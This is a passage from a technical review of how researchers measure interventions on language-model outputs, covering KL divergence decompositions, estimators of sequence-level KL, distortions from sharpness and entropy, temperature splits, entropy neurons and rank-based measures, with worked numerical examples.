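KL(p‖q) = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 − p_A) K_R

which is the form that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, use to locate differences between interventions.

Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in" the baseline probabilities are 0.15 for "Rome", 0.05 for "Paris", 0.72 for "the" and 0.08 for "central". Three interventions on this distribution each change only one of the terms:

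| Intervention | K_M | p_A K_A | (1 − p_A) K_R | KL(p‖q) | Change in logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the probabilities of "the" and "central" | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Swaps the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Raises both answers in proportion, from 0.2 to 0.6 in total | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Swapping "the" and "central" produces by far the largest KL, 1.41 nats, but leaves the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" unchanged. That KL is therefore not evidence that the intervention changed the model's recall of the location. Swapping "Rome" and "Paris" reverses the model's preference between them, but its KL is less than a tenth as large. If the two cities had a combined probability of 0.01, in the same three-to-one ratio, the reversal would add only 0.0055 nats.

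The split of KL between answer tokens and other tokens depends on which tokens A includes. If A contains only "Rome" and "Paris", a shift from "Italy" to "France" counts under the other tokens, even though it supports the same claim about location. The size of KL also depends on how concentrated the baseline distribution is, so neither the total nor its parts measure only the intervention's strength.

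Despite this, including the whole vocabulary helps when researchers search for a circuit, a subset of components meant to reproduce some behaviour of the full model. A search that optimises a task-specific measure, such as the logit difference, can end with a circuit that omits the heads working against the right answer. Such a circuit can perform the task more strongly than the full model, and so does not describe it accurately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers KL for this reason. Its algorithm did worse with task-specific measures than with KL on two tasks, including the Mary and John task, and better on a third. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that KL penalises deviations in either direction, but note that it also tracks variation researchers may not care about. Reporting the logit difference alongside the three terms of the split shows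 how much of that variation there is.

### From single tokens to whole texts

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log ratio for the text is a sum over positions:

log[p(text)/q(text)] = Σ_n log[p(y_n | y_<n) / q(y_n | y_<n)]

Here y_n is the token at position n and y_<n is everything before it. Averaging over texts that the baseline model writes turns each term into a KL divergence between next-token distributions:

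KL_text(p‖q) = E_(y∼p) [ Σ_n KL( p(·|y_<n) ‖ q(·|y_<n) ) ]

The sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the per-token KLs over text sampled from the baseline model. A per-token KL averaged over web documents can still be useful, but it doesn't measure the sequence-level KL, because neither version of the model wrote those documents. The sum also grows with length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token text reaches 6 nats, so readers need to know whether a reported value is a sum or a mean.

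There are infinitely many possible texts, so researchers estimate the expectation from samples. The simplest estimator is the average of log[p(text)/q(text)] over a few texts sampled from p. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. In the two-token example, a draw from p gives log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nine times out of ten and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 otherwise. The mean is the correct 0.368, but the standard deviation is 0.659, and one draw in ten gives a negative value even though the expectation can't be negative. A whole text also gives a negative value if it is more probable under q than under p.

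Amini and colleagues reduce this noise with Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average where that average can be calculated. They still sample texts, but at each position they compute the exact KL over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled token. In the two-token example, this gives 0.368 every time. In a real text, some noise remains because different samples lead to different contexts. Amini and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and never negative, and that its variance is no larger than that of the simple estimator. It needs no extra runs of the model, because the model already computes the probability of every possible next token in order to sample one.

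Amini and colleagues tested the Rao-Blackwellised estimator on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations from the fine-tuned model for each of 512 prompts. The simple and Rao-Blackwellised estimators both gave a mean KL of 6.76 nats. With one sample per estimate, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimator and 0.11 for the Rao-Blackwellised one. With ten samples, it was 0.05 and 0.03 respectively. The one-sample variance is roughly halved, so the simple estimator would need about twice as many samples to be equally precise. The experiment compared two sets of weights, but the same calculation works for one model with and without an activation intervention.

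Adding q(text)/p(text) − 1 to each sampled log ratio also makes every sample non-negative, and in theory it leaves the expected value unchanged. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that many reinforcement learning frameworks favour this method. It performed much worse in the film-review test, giving 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54 for one sample. The fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that had been far more probable before fine-tuning, which made the added ratio enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the wrong mean to numerical instability in computing that ratio.

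### What fixed text leaves out

Teacher forcing can hide large changes in what the intervened model would write, because it fixes the text. Suppose an intervention raises the probability that a reply begins with a French word from 0.001 to 0.5 and has no other effect. On a fixed English reply of 300 tokens, KL(p‖q) is 0.685 at the first position and zero at the others, a mean of 0.0023 per token. Yet half of the intervened model's replies are now in French. The sequence-level KL is also only 0.685, because both versions of the model continue any given opening in the same way. It measures how much the probabilities of texts changed but does not account for how different those texts are from one another.

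Small changes at every position also accumulate. If the total variation distance is 0.01 at each step, even two runs sampled to agree as often as possible have a 1% chance of picking different tokens at each step until they first differ. The chance that they produce the same 300 tokens is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The Qwen Pilot Team measured how much a few such tokens can matter. They compared the next-token distributions of the original Qwen2.5-32B and a reinforcement-trained version, using answers the trained model had written to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The JS divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions. Since JS can't exceed 0.693, its mean over all positions can hardly have been above 0.014. The team then let the original model write its own answers, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence passed a threshold. Changing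 about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, the trained model's level. Substituting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Most of the substituted tokens were plausible in their place. These differences came from training rather than an activation intervention, but tokens changed by an intervention affect later text in the same way.

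Steering can have a similarly large effect on generated text. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) chose steering settings for scoring text written by another model, then used them throughout free generation. On four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 67.6% to 25.6% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only from 63.3% to 62.1% for Qwen3-8B. A setting chosen on existing text therefore needs a separate test on text that the steered model writes. The strength setting was six times higher for the DeepSeek model, so the difference between the two models doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is inherently more robust.

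Researchers can separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of the tokens it produces. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) applies a brief steering pulse under two conditions, in which the next token is either taken from the fixed text or chosen by the model under the intervention. Comparing the conditions at the next step isolates the new token's effect. Morise measures this effect in the model's internal features, but the design works equally well for output probabilities. For generated text, *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023), a study of compressed models, proposes recording where two outputs first differ when each model always picks its most probable token. The contexts are identical up to and including that position, so any divergence between p and q up to that point is due to the intervention alone.

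## How do sharpness and entropy distort divergence measures?

KL divergence depends on the baseline distribution as well as the intervention, so the same change to the logits can give a large KL in one context and almost none in another. A change that only flattens the distribution also gives a positive KL, even though every token keeps its rank. Writing KL in terms of the logit changes shows why both effects occur.

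### KL in terms of logit changes

Let δ_y be the amount by which an intervention changes the logit of token y. Softmax then gives

q(y) = p(y) exp(δ_y) / E_p[exp δ]

where E_p means the average under the baseline distribution. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(y) − log q(y) = log E_p[exp δ] − δ_y

and averaging both sides under p turns the left side into the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = log E_p[exp δ] − E_p[δ]

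This identity is exact for logit changes of any size. Adding the same constant to every δ_y changes both terms by the same amount, so KL is unchanged.

For small changes, log E_p[exp δ] is approximately E_p[δ] plus half the variance of δ under p. The averages cancel, so

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Var_p(δ), where Var_p(δ) = Σ_y p(y) (δ_y − E_p[δ])²

The variance weights each token by its baseline probability, and it goes to zero as p concentrates on one token. To see why, replace the mean E_p[δ] with the top token's own logit change, δ_top. The mean is the number that makes the average squared distance smallest, so the replacement can only increase the sum. The top token now contributes nothing to it, and

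Var_p(δ) ≤ Σ_y p(y) (δ_y − δ_top)² ≤ (1 − p_top) R²

where R is the largest gap between the top token's logit change and any other token's. If the top token has a probability of 0.999 and no gap exceeds 3 logits, half the variance is at most 0.0045 nats.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, carry the approximation back from the logits to the model's hidden states. Let Δh be a small change to a hidden state and J the Jacobian, the matrix that converts it into logit changes. Then

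KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Δhᵀ Jᵀ F J Δh, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax output, and δᵀFδ is the variance of δ in matrix form. Mudarisov and colleagues perturbed hidden states and found that this formula predicted the resulting KL well at moderate perturbation sizes, where the KL was large enough to measure. At almost every layer, perturbations of equal length differed in KL by orders of magnitude, depending on whether the output was sensitive to their direction. The length of an activation change therefore predicts its KL poorly.

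### Small changes shrink and large ones grow

Suppose there are two tokens, the top one has baseline probability π, and an intervention lowers its logit by d. The identity becomes

KL(p‖q) = log(π e^(−d) + 1 − π) + πd

and gives these values in nats:

| Drop in the top token's logit | Baseline probability 0.6 | Baseline probability 0.9 | Baseline probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.0015 |
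| 2 | 0.469 | 0.294 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 2.094 | 2.256 | 0.856 |
| 12 | 6.284 | 8.497 | 7.275 |

Lowering the top token's logit by 2 gives eleven times as much KL when its probability starts at 0.6 as when it starts at 0.99. Even a drop of 4 at 0.99 gives a KL of only 0.389, less than a drop of 2 at 0.6. For larger drops, the order reverses, with the 0.9 case overtaking the 0.6 case at about 4.3 logits and the 0.99 case overtaking the 0.6 case at about 9.4.

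Sharpness makes KL smaller for small logit drops and larger for large ones because of the rate at which KL grows. Differentiating the formula shows that KL grows by p(top) − q(top) nats per logit of further drop, which is the probability that the top token has already lost. A token at 0.99 leads its rival by log 99, or 4.6 logits. After a drop of 2 logits, it still has a probability of 0.93, so KL is still small. Once the drop is well past 4.6 logits, the token has lost nearly all of its 0.99, and each further logit adds almost 0.99 nats. In the 0.6 case, each further logit adds at most 0.6 nats.

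The small-change formula also becomes inaccurate at smaller changes when the baseline is sharp. For a drop of 2, half the variance is 0.48, 0.18 and 0.020 in the three cases. The first estimate is close to the exact KL of 0.469, but the third is less than half the exact value of 0.042.

Other divergences have the same problem. For a drop of 2 logits, at baselines of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, KL(q‖p) is 0.394, 0.408 and 0.077 nats, and total variation is 0.43, 0.35 and 0.06. As the drop grows, KL(q‖p) levels off at −log(1 − π), which is 0.92 nats for a baseline of 0.6 and 4.6 for 0.99, and total variation levels off at π. Both measures are therefore smaller for the 0.99 baseline than for the 0.6 baseline at small drops, and larger at large ones. For total variation, the order switches at about 5 logits.

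Real outputs differ enough in sharpness to distort comparisons of KL. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's next-token distributions. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. A two-token distribution of (0.997, 0.003) has an entropy of 0.02, and lowering its top logit by 2 gives a KL of 0.013. Six equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.79, and lowering one of their logits by 2 gives a KL of 0.178. A steering vector could therefore produce a much smaller KL on chat replies than on web documents, even if it changes the logits by the same amount in both.

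A model's entropy also depends on who wrote the text, even when the format is the same. G. and Lindsey gave five instruction-tuned models their own and each other's replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The gap between its own and other models' replies was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In OLMo-3 32B, which has published checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap was essentially absent in the base version and appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations. Comparing the KL an intervention produces in a base model and in its chat version, or in a small model and a large one, therefore mixes differences in how the models respond to the intervention with differences in how sharp their distributions were beforehand.

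### Evidence from low-entropy outputs

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ran into this problem while testing whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They blocked the answer tokens' attention to the prompt, so that the prompt could influence the answer only through the reasoning. The KL divergence between the normal and blocked answer distributions was meant to measure how much the answer depended directly on the prompt. They also measured the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to each token's embedding, and computed the share of the total that fell on prompt tokens.

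Many answer distributions were nearly deterministic in a Gemma 3 model trained by reinforcement learning to repair code. The KL measure depended strongly on the entropy of the unblocked answer and rose and fell as that entropy changed, while the gradient measure varied much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues conclude that large KL values at low entropy may partly reflect the instability of comparing peaked distributions, and use the gradient measure as their main one.

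The two-token example gives a plausible mechanism. When the model is nearly certain of its answer, the KL is close to zero if the block only reduces that answer's lead, and several nats if the block overturns it. But the gradient measure's smoothness doesn't prove that it is right. The gradient at the logits is the predicted distribution minus 1 at the correct token, so it also shrinks as the model becomes certain of the correct answer. Dividing by the total cancels much of that shrinkage, which would make the share smoother whether or not it tracks dependence on the prompt. Dependence on the prompt could itself vary with entropy, since confident answers may come from different kinds of problems.

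Jia and colleagues also compared the measures with independent judgments of faithfulness. They gave Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model science questions with hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, which it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the gradient measures. But the KL from blocking the answer's access to the reasoning was smaller for Qwen, which wrongly suggested that Qwen was less faithful. Sharpness may not be the reason, because the two models differ in many other ways. Jia and colleagues still recommend KL when only a model's output probabilities are available, since gradients require access to its weights.

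An earlier experiment on GPT-2 small found that KL can change the apparent shape of a model's response. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved an early activation step by step toward another activation and measured the change in output at each step. Researchers had previously found "activation plateaus", stretches where the output hardly changes before it starts to change steeply. These plateaus had been interpreted as a sign that the model corrects small errors in its activations.

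Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL produced a similar step-like curve when they moved the final activation in a straight line just before the unembedding. No later layers could correct an error at that point, so they suspected the curve was an artifact of KL or softmax. The identity supports this, because if the logits change in proportion to the number of steps, KL starts out proportional to the square of that number, which looks flat near zero. A sharp baseline prolongs the flat part until the top token's lead is nearly gone. Plotting the square root of KL would straighten the start of the curve but not remove the delay caused by sharpness.

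Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the straight-line (L2) distance between the final-layer activations with and without the perturbation. Plateaus still appeared around real activations with this measure, so the caveat weakens the evidence from KL curves but doesn't refute the error-correction account. Their comparison between types of activation also gave similar results with both measures.

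### Changes of temperature

Some interventions change only how confident the output is. Temperature T divides every logit by T before softmax, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. In probabilities, this means raising p to a power a = 1/T and rescaling:

p_a(y) = p(y)^a / Z_a, where Z_a = Σ_k p(k)^a

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to q = (0.523, 0.279, 0.198). The tokens stay in the same order, and KL(p‖q) is 0.069 nats. Swapping the probabilities of the second and third tokens instead gives q = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the KL is also 0.069 nats. The KL alone therefore doesn't show whether an intervention changed the model's confidence or its ranking of the tokens.

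A change of temperature has a logit change of δ_y = (a − 1) log p(y), apart from a constant, so for small changes

KL(p‖p_a) ≈ ½ (a − 1)² Var_p(log p)

When the temperature changes, δ is larger for sharper baselines, so the pattern differs from the one in the earlier table. For two tokens, setting the temperature to 2 gives a KL of 0.005 when the top token starts at 0.6, 0.072 at 0.9 and 0.063 at 0.99. The KL approaches zero only for still sharper baselines. No single factor can correct for sharpness, because its effect depends on the kind of logit change.

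### Separating sharpness from rearrangement

A standard result in the geometry of exponential families makes it possible to divide KL(q‖p) into a part that a change of temperature can account for and a part that it can't. The distributions p_a form such a family, with log p(y) as the quantity that a multiplies. Choose a so that p_a fits q as closely as possible, which means minimising

KL(q‖p_a) = −H(q) − a E_q[log p] + log Z_a

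Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the condition

E_(p_a)[log p] = E_q[log p]

so the best-fitting p_a has the same average log p as q. The left side rises with a at a rate equal to the variance of log p under p_a, a case of a covariance identity that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, prove. There is therefore at most one solution, provided that p isn't uniform.

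Now subtract the fitted divergence from the whole one:

KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p_a) = E_q[log p_a − log p] = (a − 1) E_q[log p] − log Z_a

Because q and p_a have the same average log p, E_(p_a) can replace E_q on the right. What results is exactly KL(p_a‖p), so

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_a) + KL(p_a‖p)

The first term on the right is the rearrangement that remains after the best change of temperature, and the second is the sharpness term.

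For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the best a is 0.369, which corresponds to a temperature of about 2.7, and p_a is (0.472, 0.297, 0.230). The total divergence of 0.234 nats consists of 0.110 from rearrangement and 0.124 from sharpness. A temperature change alone could therefore have produced more than half of the divergence, even though the intervention also changed the most likely token.

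The split works only if the baseline p gives every token some probability, as softmax does but top-p sampling doesn't, and if the average of log p under q lies strictly between the lowest and highest values of log p. The best a can be negative, which reverses the tokens' probability ranking. With a large vocabulary, this happens only when q puts most of its probability on tokens that were extremely improbable before the intervention. If the researcher allows only positive values of a in such a case, the two terms no longer add up to the total. The identity holds only for KL(q‖p). Splitting KL(p‖q) requires exchanging the roles of p and q and rescaling the intervened distribution instead.

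The sharpness term isn't the same thing as a change in entropy. These three interventions on p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) show the difference:

| Intervened distribution | KL(q‖p) | Rearrangement | Sharpness term | Change in entropy | Change in logit difference, first minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2: (0.523, 0.279, 0.198) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 | +0.14 | −1.48 |
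| First two tokens swapped: (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 | −2.51 |

Swapping the probabilities of the first two tokens leaves the entropy unchanged, but the split assigns more than half of the divergence to sharpness. This happens because the swap moves probability to a token that was less likely beforehand, which lowers the average of log p. Whenever that average falls, flattening the baseline by some amount brings the baseline closer to the intervened distribution. Here the best fit is almost uniform, with a = −0.008. The sharpness term should therefore be read as the part of the divergence that rescaling could imitate, not as evidence that the intervention works by rescaling.

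A researcher could instead choose the temperature at which the rescaled baseline has the same entropy as q. The swap would then count entirely as rearrangement, which is closer to intuition. But the two parts usually don't sum to the total divergence. For q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), they are 0.144 and 0.027, which leaves 0.064 of the 0.234 unassigned.

Li and colleagues used a simpler temperature check to find out how training had changed a language model. Their method trains a model on its own answers, sampled at first at a low temperature, without checking whether they are correct. If the model could fit those answers perfectly at each position, training would have only the effect of lowering the original model's sampling temperature. To test this, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training, using the same 240 partial answers for both versions.

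A single value of a, fitted to all 240 contexts together, was 1.104, so the trained model was slightly sharper overall. After this rescaling, the mean KL was 0.0462 nats. We can't tell what share of the change was sharpening without the KL before rescaling. The remaining KL also includes any variation in temperature between contexts, which a separate fit for each context would have removed. The most probable token differed by more than a small margin in seven contexts, which is clearer evidence of a change beyond sharpening because no positive temperature can change the order of tokens. Order-based measures have this advantage over divergences in general. Li and colleagues don't claim that these seven reversals caused the trained model's higher accuracy in mathematics.

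### Interventions that act mainly on entropy

Language models have components that come close to producing a pure change of temperature. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which earlier researchers had noticed in GPT-2. These neurons are in the final MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, yet they have almost no direct effect on any particular token's logit.

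Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect of entropy neurons to the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix nearly zeroes out about a dozen of them. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those dimensions. Their output makes the residual vector longer without favouring any token, so normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. If a neuron adds a vector half as long as the residual vector and at right angles to it, the length grows by 12% and the differences between logits shrink by about 11%, which is close to setting the temperature to 1.12.

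To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it at its original value. For randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference to the effect on the model's loss. For entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and ablating them changed the entropy with little effect on the predicted token.

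Intervening on a single neuron can change the output entropy a lot. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a 100-token passage twice in a row, the model became very confident on the second copy. Holding one entropy neuron down to its average value from the first copy lowered the entropy by up to a further 70%. A researcher who measured only KL could mistake such a neuron for one that stores information about the text.

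The same study also describes "token frequency neurons", which change entropy by moving the output toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. One such neuron in Pythia 410M raises entropy by bringing the output closer to those frequencies. Its effect can't be reduced to a change of temperature because it favours some tokens over others, but an increase in entropy alone would not distinguish it from an entropy neuron.

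Normalisation also gives other interventions an unintended temperature component. Adding a steering vector usually lengthens the residual vector, which flattens the model's existing preferences in addition to promoting whatever the steering vector promotes. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual vector and sharpens the remaining preferences. Rushing and Nanda found that this mechanism explains part of the apparent self-repair after an ablation.

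More recently, *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (2026) looked for directions that control entropy. It gave open-source models a choice between two options with no correct answer and instructed them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models shifted their entropy in the requested direction, and more explicit instructions worked better. Contrasting activations under the different instructions yielded a linear direction, and steering along it changed entropy without any instruction. This is evidence of a causal effect on entropy, but with only two options, a vector that favours one of them also lowers entropy. Reversing the options would help to separate general confidence from a preference for one answer.

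Steering along a direction that predicts a model's output entropy does not necessarily change that entropy. G. and Lindsey sorted hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the entropy of the coming prediction and averaged them in bins, and the averages formed an ordered curve. They then steered the model toward each of 20 points on that curve, whose target entropies spanned 0.93 nats. The output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 in web text. The slopes of output entropy against target entropy were 0.011 and 0.035, whereas control would have given a slope near 1.

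Sharpness might explain part of the result in chat. For a small logit change, the change in entropy is approximately

H(q) − H(p) ≈ −Cov_p(δ, log p)

and this covariance, like the variance behind KL, vanishes as p concentrates on one token. But web text has much flatter distributions, and there the effect was almost as small. The test used only eight contexts of each kind, though the slopes are so far below 1 that more contexts are unlikely to reverse the conclusion for this model.

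G. and Lindsey did find a representation that affects entropy. They sorted hidden states by how improbable the latest input token had been and averaged them. When they steered toward these averages, output entropy rose with the target and by roughly as much. The surprise test steered layers 0 to 39 at half strength, while the entropy test steered layers 4 to 20 at one and a half times full strength, so the comparison isn't precise. The result is compatible with the entropy direction found in the two-option task, because that direction came from contrasting instructions, not from sorting states by measured entropy.

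### What the remedies cost

Reporting the change in entropy alongside KL is the easiest remedy, since both are computed from the same two distributions. In the earlier example, knowing that entropy rose by 0.21 would have let the reader rule out a swap of the last two tokens' probabilities, because a swap leaves entropy unchanged. But the average change in entropy can be zero when an intervention sharpens some positions and flattens others, so the spread matters too. Entropy also barely responds at very sharp positions, so a small change there is weak evidence that an intervention leaves the model's confidence unchanged.

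Stratifying means sorting positions by baseline entropy and reporting KL separately for each group. This prevents a difference in text, format or training stage from being mistaken for a difference in the strength of an intervention. The groups must be based on the entropy of the baseline distribution p, because sorting by the entropy of the intervened distribution q would select positions by the outcome. The main drawback is the amount of data required. In Llama's chat replies, half of the positions have an entropy of 0.02 nats or less, so a researcher may need many replies to fill the higher-entropy groups. Positions in the same group can still respond differently, because entropy doesn't measure which tokens an intervention affects. Controls with a matched change in entropy are stricter, but they require tuning the strength of another intervention.

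The temperature split needs no additional runs of the model, but it requires a numerical search for a and the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position. Many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the top few tokens. The larger problem is that the split is hard to interpret, as the swapped tokens showed. It is most useful when the rearrangement term is close to zero, because the intervention then did almost nothing that a change of temperature couldn't have done. A large sharpness term is much weaker evidence, and researchers should check it against the actual change in entropy.

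Measures in logit space do not weight changes by baseline probability. In the two-token table, lowering one logit by 2 changes the logit difference by 2 whether the top token starts at 0.6 or at 0.99. The change is the same at both baselines only if the intervention adds a fixed amount to a logit. If it rescales all the logits, as entropy neurons do, the logit difference exaggerates its effect on sharp outputs. Setting the temperature to 2 reduces the difference by 0.2 when the top token starts at 0.6 and by 2.3 when it starts at 0.99.

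A logit difference also covers only two tokens. The plain standard deviation of δ covers the whole vocabulary, but it weights all 50,000 tokens equally, so it mostly reflects tokens that the model would almost never produce. The L2 distance between final activations, which Giglemiani and colleagues measured, avoids choosing tokens but includes movement in dimensions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. An entropy neuron can move the activation a long way in those dimensions, and the distance alone would not show that the neuron's only effect on the output was to make the model less confident.

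## What do top-1 and rank-based measures show that divergences do not?

If a model always outputs its most probable token, an intervention changes the next token only if it changes which token is most probable. A divergence doesn't show whether this happened, but measures based on token rank can. Changing the temperature doesn't affect these measures. However, they don't measure how far the probabilities moved, and some depend mostly on tokens the model would almost never produce.

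### Measures of order

The top-1 change rate is the share of positions where the most probable token differs between p and q. It counts a change to any other token, whereas the share of predictions flipped, as Makelov and colleagues used it, counts only changes to the intended alternative.

The other measures use ranks, where rank 1 is the most probable token. Suppose an intervention changes a five-token distribution after "The Colosseum is in" as follows:

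| Token | Baseline probability | Baseline rank | Intervened probability | Intervened rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Italy | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 |
| the | 0.10 | 4 | 0.07 | 5 |
| central | 0.05 | 5 | 0.08 | 4 |

The top token changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If "Paris" is the target, its rank goes from 3 to 1, and its reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank) goes from 0.33 to 1. Top-k overlap is the share of the baseline's k most probable tokens that remain in the top k after the intervention. Here it is 0 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3.

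Spearman correlation compares the two complete rankings. With V tokens, no ties, and d_y for the change in the rank of token y,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_y d_y² / [V(V² − 1)]

Spearman's ρ is 1 when the order is unchanged and −1 when it is reversed. The squared rank changes in the example add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure from research on search engines, averages the top-d overlap A_d over all depths d and gives each depth less weight than the one before:

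RBO = (1 − φ) Σ_d φ^(d−1) A_d

The constant φ lies between 0 and 1, and A_d is 1 once d reaches the size of the vocabulary. In the example, the overlaps A_1 to A_5 are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 1, which give an RBO of 0.36 for φ = 0.5 and 0.84 for φ = 0.9. Because the same two rankings can give such different values, an RBO can't be interpreted without knowing φ.

### Temperature can't change the order

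*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) gives a one-line proof that temperature preserves order. With a = 1/T as before, any two tokens i and j satisfy

log[p_a(i) / p_a(j)] = a(ℓ_i − ℓ_j)

Since a is positive, the right side has the same sign at every temperature, so the more probable token in the pair stays more probable. This holds for every pair, so every rank stays the same. All the measures above depend only on ranks, so a pure change of temperature gives a top-1 change rate of 0, overlaps of 1 and a Spearman correlation of 1. Li and colleagues point out that this is true even if the temperature differs from one context to the next.

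To change the order, an intervention has to move logits relative to one another. Token j overtakes token i when its logit gains more on i's than the lead i started with:

δ_j − δ_i > ℓ_i − ℓ_j

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* works out one such case, a weighted average of two models' logits. If the wrong token's logit is 1 higher than the right token's in the "specialist" model and 3 lower in its "ancestor", the right token moves ahead of the wrong one in the average once the specialist's weight falls below 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The paper describes this as making the right token the most probable one, which also requires that no third token has a higher averaged logit.

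Any reversal that isn't a rounding error therefore rules out a pure change of temperature. Li and colleagues counted a reversal only if the two competing tokens were more than 0.125 apart both before and after training. Seven reversals met this threshold, and an eighth did not. They also ran the original model twice and got identical logits, so random variation between its runs could not have produced the reversals.

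### Reordering and flattening in one experiment

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) uses the temperature result to show that an intervention does more than flatten a distribution. The paper appends 20 random vectors to a prompt, drawing every entry from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the entries in the model's embedding table. This alters the input instead of an intermediate activation, but the comparison between p and q works the same way.

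They gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and compared the distributions of the first token of the answer with and without the vectors. They averaged over 16 random draws per problem. For comparison, they rescaled the baseline logits to temperatures of 2 and 3. The table gives their results, with the JS divergence converted from bits to nats:

| Measure | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Random vectors |
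|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the baseline | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| JS divergence from the baseline | 0.042 | 0.151 | 0.091 |
| Probability outside the baseline's top 10 | 5.2% | 29.1% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy on the problems | 20.8% | 1.4% | 73.3% |

JS alone doesn't distinguish the effect of the random vectors from that of a temperature between 2 and 3. The Spearman correlation shows that the vectors also reordered the tokens. But temperature changes have a correlation of 1.000 by definition, because they preserve token order, and almost any other intervention would have a correlation below 1. A reader would need the correlation for something ordinary, such as a slight rewording of the problem, to tell whether 0.709 is a lot of reordering.

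The random vectors also flattened the distribution, raising mean entropy from 0.133 to 0.194 nats over the first 5% of generated tokens. The experiment therefore shows both reordering and flattening, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the divergence each accounts for. The temperature split of KL could have provided an estimate.

The difference in accuracy looks large, since the model solved 73.9% of the problems at temperature 1 without the vectors. *From Noise to Diversity* attributes the difference to reordering, which it describes as less harmful than flattening. However, the high temperatures applied to every token of the answer, whereas the vectors' effect on the output faded after the opening. The study also included temperatures that fell gradually from 2 to 1. With a linear decrease and 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 73.6% of the problems at least once, compared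 with 91.8% at a constant temperature of 1 and 92.8% with new random vectors for each attempt. But the decrease lasted 547 tokens, so the disturbance still wasn't brief. Raising the temperature for only the first few tokens would be a fairer comparison.

The same study replaced the trained vectors of three published prompting methods with random ones. This changed accuracy on MATH-500 by −0.3 to +2.8 percentage points in the small model and by −1.5 to 0 points in a 7-billion-parameter version. The study concludes that most of the methods' benefit comes from inserting vectors, whatever they contain. But the trained vectors hardly helped the small model, whose accuracy was 73.0% without any vectors and 72.3% to 74.1% with the trained ones.

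### When the top token and the divergence disagree

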